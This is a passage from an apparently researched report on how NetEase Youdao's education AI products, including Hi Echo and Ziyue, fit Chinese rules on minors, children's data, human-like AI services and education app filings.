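- **LobsterAI**, the open-source agent that Youdao released in 2026. An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so the safeguards to look for include limits on what it can do without the user's permission. Because the code is open, a programmer can compare it with Youdao's claims.
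- **有道有据**, Youdao's knowledge agent, and the claim that it cites its sources. A citation helps a user check an answer, but the source may be wrong or may not support what the agent wrote.
- **Criticism of Ziyue's factual errors**, and any reply from Youdao.
- **Published safety evaluations and policies.** These include system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and known risks, and frontier safety policies, which set out what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerously capable.
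- **The Chinese industry's AI safety commitments.** The list of signatories would show whether NetEase or Youdao has joined. As a group may sign through a subsidiary, the legal names matter here too.

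## How minors are protected in Youdao's education AI

Many of Youdao's AI products are for students, so the company is subject to rules on minors as well as the general filing duty. These rules are detailed, but little public evidence shows how Youdao follows them. Most of that evidence comes from app store listings, remarks by its chief executive, Zhou Feng, and Beijing's list of education apps.

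### What a child may be shown

Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires every provider of public generative AI to publish who its service is for and which occasions and uses it suits. The provider must also take "effective measures" to stop minors from relying too heavily on the service or becoming addicted to it. The article sets no age or time limits and leaves the provider to decide which measures are effective.

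According to Xie, Ren and Zhou, the recommendation rules require a minors' mode that restricts the types of content a child sees and the time the child spends on the service.

The Cyber Security Association of China published a voluntary standard specifically on generative AI for minors, T/CSAC 023-2025, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引*, on 31 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 December. Hangzhou NetEase Zhiqi, the NetEase company that helped draft the national safety standard, also helped draft this one. This shows the group has expertise in the subject, but it is not evidence that Youdao's products meet the standard.

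The age rating is the only product setting that is easy to find. App Pricing Lab's *Hi Echo 虚拟人口语私教*, a page compiled from App Store data, lists Hi Echo, Youdao's AI tutor for spoken English, as 4+. Youdao's children's dictionary has the same rating in its App Store listing. This is Apple's lowest age band and is weak evidence about a chatbot's replies. No minors' mode is confirmed for either app.

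The search did not cover the detailed specifications for minors' modes or the Education Ministry's 2025 guidance on generative AI in schools. A school that wants to use a Youdao product should check both.

### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

The strictest rules for children are in the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. The CAC and four other authorities issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation.

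These measures apply to AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in order to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. For children, they require the following:

- Providers may not offer any minor a virtual relative, a virtual partner or a similar intimate relationship.
- A child under 14 needs a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other human-like service.
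- Providers must take effective steps to identify minors, switch them to a minors' mode and give users a way to contest the decision.
- The minors' mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of real life.
- Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

Article 8 also bans content for minors that could cause extreme emotions, encourage bad habits or lead them to copy unsafe behaviour. For users of any age, it bans flattery that creates emotional dependence. If a user clearly talks about suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

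The fines are small for a company of Youdao's size. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), for cases that harm someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would probably cost it far more.

### Whether the rules cover Hi Echo

The measures exempt learning and education services only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction, so calling Hi Echo an education app is not enough to exempt it.

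Hi Echo probably meets the first part of the definition, imitation of a person. In the app's App Store listing, *Hi Echo 虚拟人口语私教*, NetEase Youdao calls the tutor "human-like" and says the tutor patiently keeps asking questions to draw the user into longer conversations. *NetEase Youdao launches first large model in education* (Cheng, 2023) describes an on-screen character with "vivid facial expressions" that guides users "in an amiable way".

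The second part, sustained emotional interaction, is harder to settle. Hi Echo is available around the clock, and its topics include personal matters and life experiences. Youdao has expanded the set topics from 68 at launch to 88, and users can also talk freely. It markets the app as relief for people with social anxiety.

But Hi Echo's listing is mostly about language practice. The app scores each round of conversation for vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar, and suggests improvements in grammar, word choice and style. When Youdao mentions social anxiety in the listing, it means the stress of speaking practice and is not offering the tutor as a cure for loneliness. Human teachers are often friendly too, and it would be odd if friendliness alone turned a lesson into emotional support.

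On this description, Hi Echo probably falls outside the measures, but free conversation could change that. If a child tells the tutor about being bullied at school, and it responds briefly, corrects the child's grammar and returns to the exercise, it is still teaching English. If it comforts the child at length, remembers the story and asks about it the next day, it is much closer to a companion.

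The facts that would decide the matter are therefore about the tutor's behaviour:

- how it replies when a user talks about feelings
- whether it remembers personal details from one session to the next
- whether free conversation stays tied to language practice
- whether Youdao promotes it as company or emotional support

A tester with an ordinary account could check most of these in a few days, but the answer might still be arguable because the law is vague. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) argues that the measures need clearer definitions and proposes a general definition backed by a list of examples.

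If the measures cover Hi Echo, Youdao would need to get parental consent for users under 14 and provide a minors' mode and guardian controls. The ban on virtual relatives and partners would not affect an ordinary tutor.

Youdao might also have to give the regulator the safety assessment report required of human-like services. A provider must submit this report when it launches such a service, adds a human-like feature, or reaches one million users or 100,000 monthly active users. Hi Echo came out almost three years before the measures took effect, so its number of users could matter more than its launch. Youdao's user figure from November 2023 does not show whether the requirement applies, because it is old and counts registered users, not active ones.

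In April 2026, the authorities published a separate draft on "digital virtual humans", which may fit Hi Echo more closely, since Youdao calls it a "virtual human" in the app's name. According to Xie and colleagues, the draft would require a conspicuous "digital human" label on screen for as long as the character appears. It would apply whether or not the interaction is emotional.

### What may be done with a child's data

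Article 11 of the Interim Measures bars providers from collecting personal information they do not need and from unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that identify a user. It also requires them to handle requests to see, correct or delete personal data. Under Article 7, providers need consent or another legal basis before they train a model on personal information.

The human-like measures go further, requiring the providers they cover to let users copy and delete their chat history and to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. Article 28 of China's Personal Information Protection Law classes all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. So if Hi Echo is covered, Youdao would need separate consent to train Ziyue on a 12-year-old's personal information from conversations with it.

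Companies that handle minors' data must also report on a compliance audit every year. The CAC announced the reporting procedure on 29 December 2025 and opened an online system for it the same day, with the first reports due by the end of January 2026. Han Kun's data compliance team (2026) explains in *国家网信办启动未成年人个人信息保护合规审计报送* that the notice sets no minimum size, so a company with only a few young users has to report too. The team lists education among the sectors that need to pay particular attention, and expects regulators to focus on these sectors and on companies that hold data on many minors, for example more than a million.

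Youdao almost certainly has to report an audit, because it makes products for schoolchildren. The audit appears on page 91 of its Form 20-F for 2025, but a description of the duty there does not prove that Youdao met the deadline. A record of the submission and the audit's scope would be better evidence, since an audit of the course business, for example, might not cover Hi Echo's voice data.

Three searches returned no children's privacy terms for a current Youdao product. The searches did not cover the apps themselves, which may well contain such terms. The only Youdao policy returned was the *U-Dictionary Privacy Policy* (2020), which describes how a Hong Kong company handles U-Dictionary users' data. That policy is six years old, comes from a different legal entity and is not a children's policy, so it does not show how Hi Echo handles a child's data.

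Youdao says in its app store listings that Hi Echo keeps every round of conversation in full to score it. Youdao does not explain there whether the app keeps a transcript or a recording, how long it keeps either, or whether it uses them for training. Whether it keeps recordings matters because a child's voice is harder to anonymize than text.

The App Store privacy label for 有道精品课, Youdao's course app for students and parents, has a section headed "Data Used to Track You". Apple uses this heading for data that a developer links with other companies' data for advertising, or shares with data brokers. The label covers the app as a whole, so it does not show that Youdao tracks children, but a parent could reasonably ask whether a child's account is exempt.

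### Whether Ziyue teaches or gives answers

When Youdao launched Ziyue in July 2023, Zhou responded to the worry that students would use it to cheat on homework. TechNode reported that he said the product guides students to learn better and does not teach them to slack off. He told Cheng that the technology would offer students personal tutoring while "guiding them in exploring answers on their own, just like human teachers".

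The Interim Measures do not require an AI tutor to withhold answers. The closest rule is Article 10's duty to prevent over-reliance, since a child who copies every answer is arguably relying too much on the tool. Whether Ziyue teaches or just gives answers therefore depends largely on how Youdao designs each product.

Hi Echo fits Zhou's claim best. The student has to speak, and the tutor asks questions and comments on the attempt, so there is no finished answer to copy.

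The claim is harder to assess for homework tools. The Dictionary Pen X6 Pro explains a multiple-choice question in stages, which is better for learning than giving only the letter of the answer. But a student can skip to the end of the explanation, and a clear analysis of the choices usually reveals the right one.

The course app has features of both kinds. Youdao advertises a diagnosis of the student's weak points and a collection of past mistakes, which a good teacher might also use. It also advertises essay correction and a tool that looks up a question from a photograph. Photo search can help a student who is stuck, but it is also an obvious way to get homework answers without working them out. Whether students must attempt a question before seeing the answer is therefore important, but no such requirement is confirmed.

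Youdao's clearest written promise on this point is in *Youdao Dictionary*, the App Store listing for its main dictionary. Youdao says there that the app explains the correct answer and teaches how to solve the problem. However, the promise concerns practice for the college English tests, so it has little bearing on younger children.

Zhou has since become more ambitious. *Youdao expands beyond education with AI-powered products* (Cheng, 2025) reports his view that education AI is moving from "Level 3 proactive learning assistance" towards "Level 4 virtual teachers". The article does not define the levels or give any evidence of what students learned. Youdao's mathematics score is not evidence of learning either, because a model that solves nearly every problem can also do a child's homework for them.

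A proper test would compare the scores of students who had used Ziyue with those of similar students who had not, on an exam taken without AI. The search did not cover independent studies of this kind, so some may exist.

### Beijing's list of education apps

Education apps have a filing procedure of their own, separate from the CAC's procedures for algorithms and generative AI. Beijing's May 2026 list, which carries the word "whitelist" in its title, has 471 entries. Five of them name Beijing NetEase Youdao Computer System as the provider:

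| App | Version | Device | Filing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 少儿词典 (children's dictionary) | Not stated | Phone | 教APP备1100026号 |
| 有道口语 (spoken English) | Custom | Phone | 教APP备1100029号 |
| 有道智能学习助手 (smart learning assistant) | Student | Phone | 教APP备1102889号 |
| 有道编程 (coding) | Student | Tablet | 教APP备1103077号 |
| HiEcho | Student | Phone | 教APP备1103105号 |

An entry on the app list shows that a company has a filing number for an app on a particular type of device and operating system. The list has no column for the AI model, its safety tests, users' ages or the privacy audit. Separate rules govern what officials check before they list an app, so an entry alone does not show that anyone tested the answers an AI tutor gives to children. A school that finds 教APP备1103105号 on Hi Echo's page still needs the generative AI filing number for the model.

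Youdao filed a student version of Hi Echo, so it would struggle to argue that it did not expect minors to use it, although "student" can also mean an adult at university.

The course app 有道精品课 does not appear on the Beijing list under that name, even though the App Store shows the same Beijing company as its developer. Youdao may still have filed it in another province or under another name. For current records, the Beijing list refers readers to the Education Ministry's national search system for these filings.
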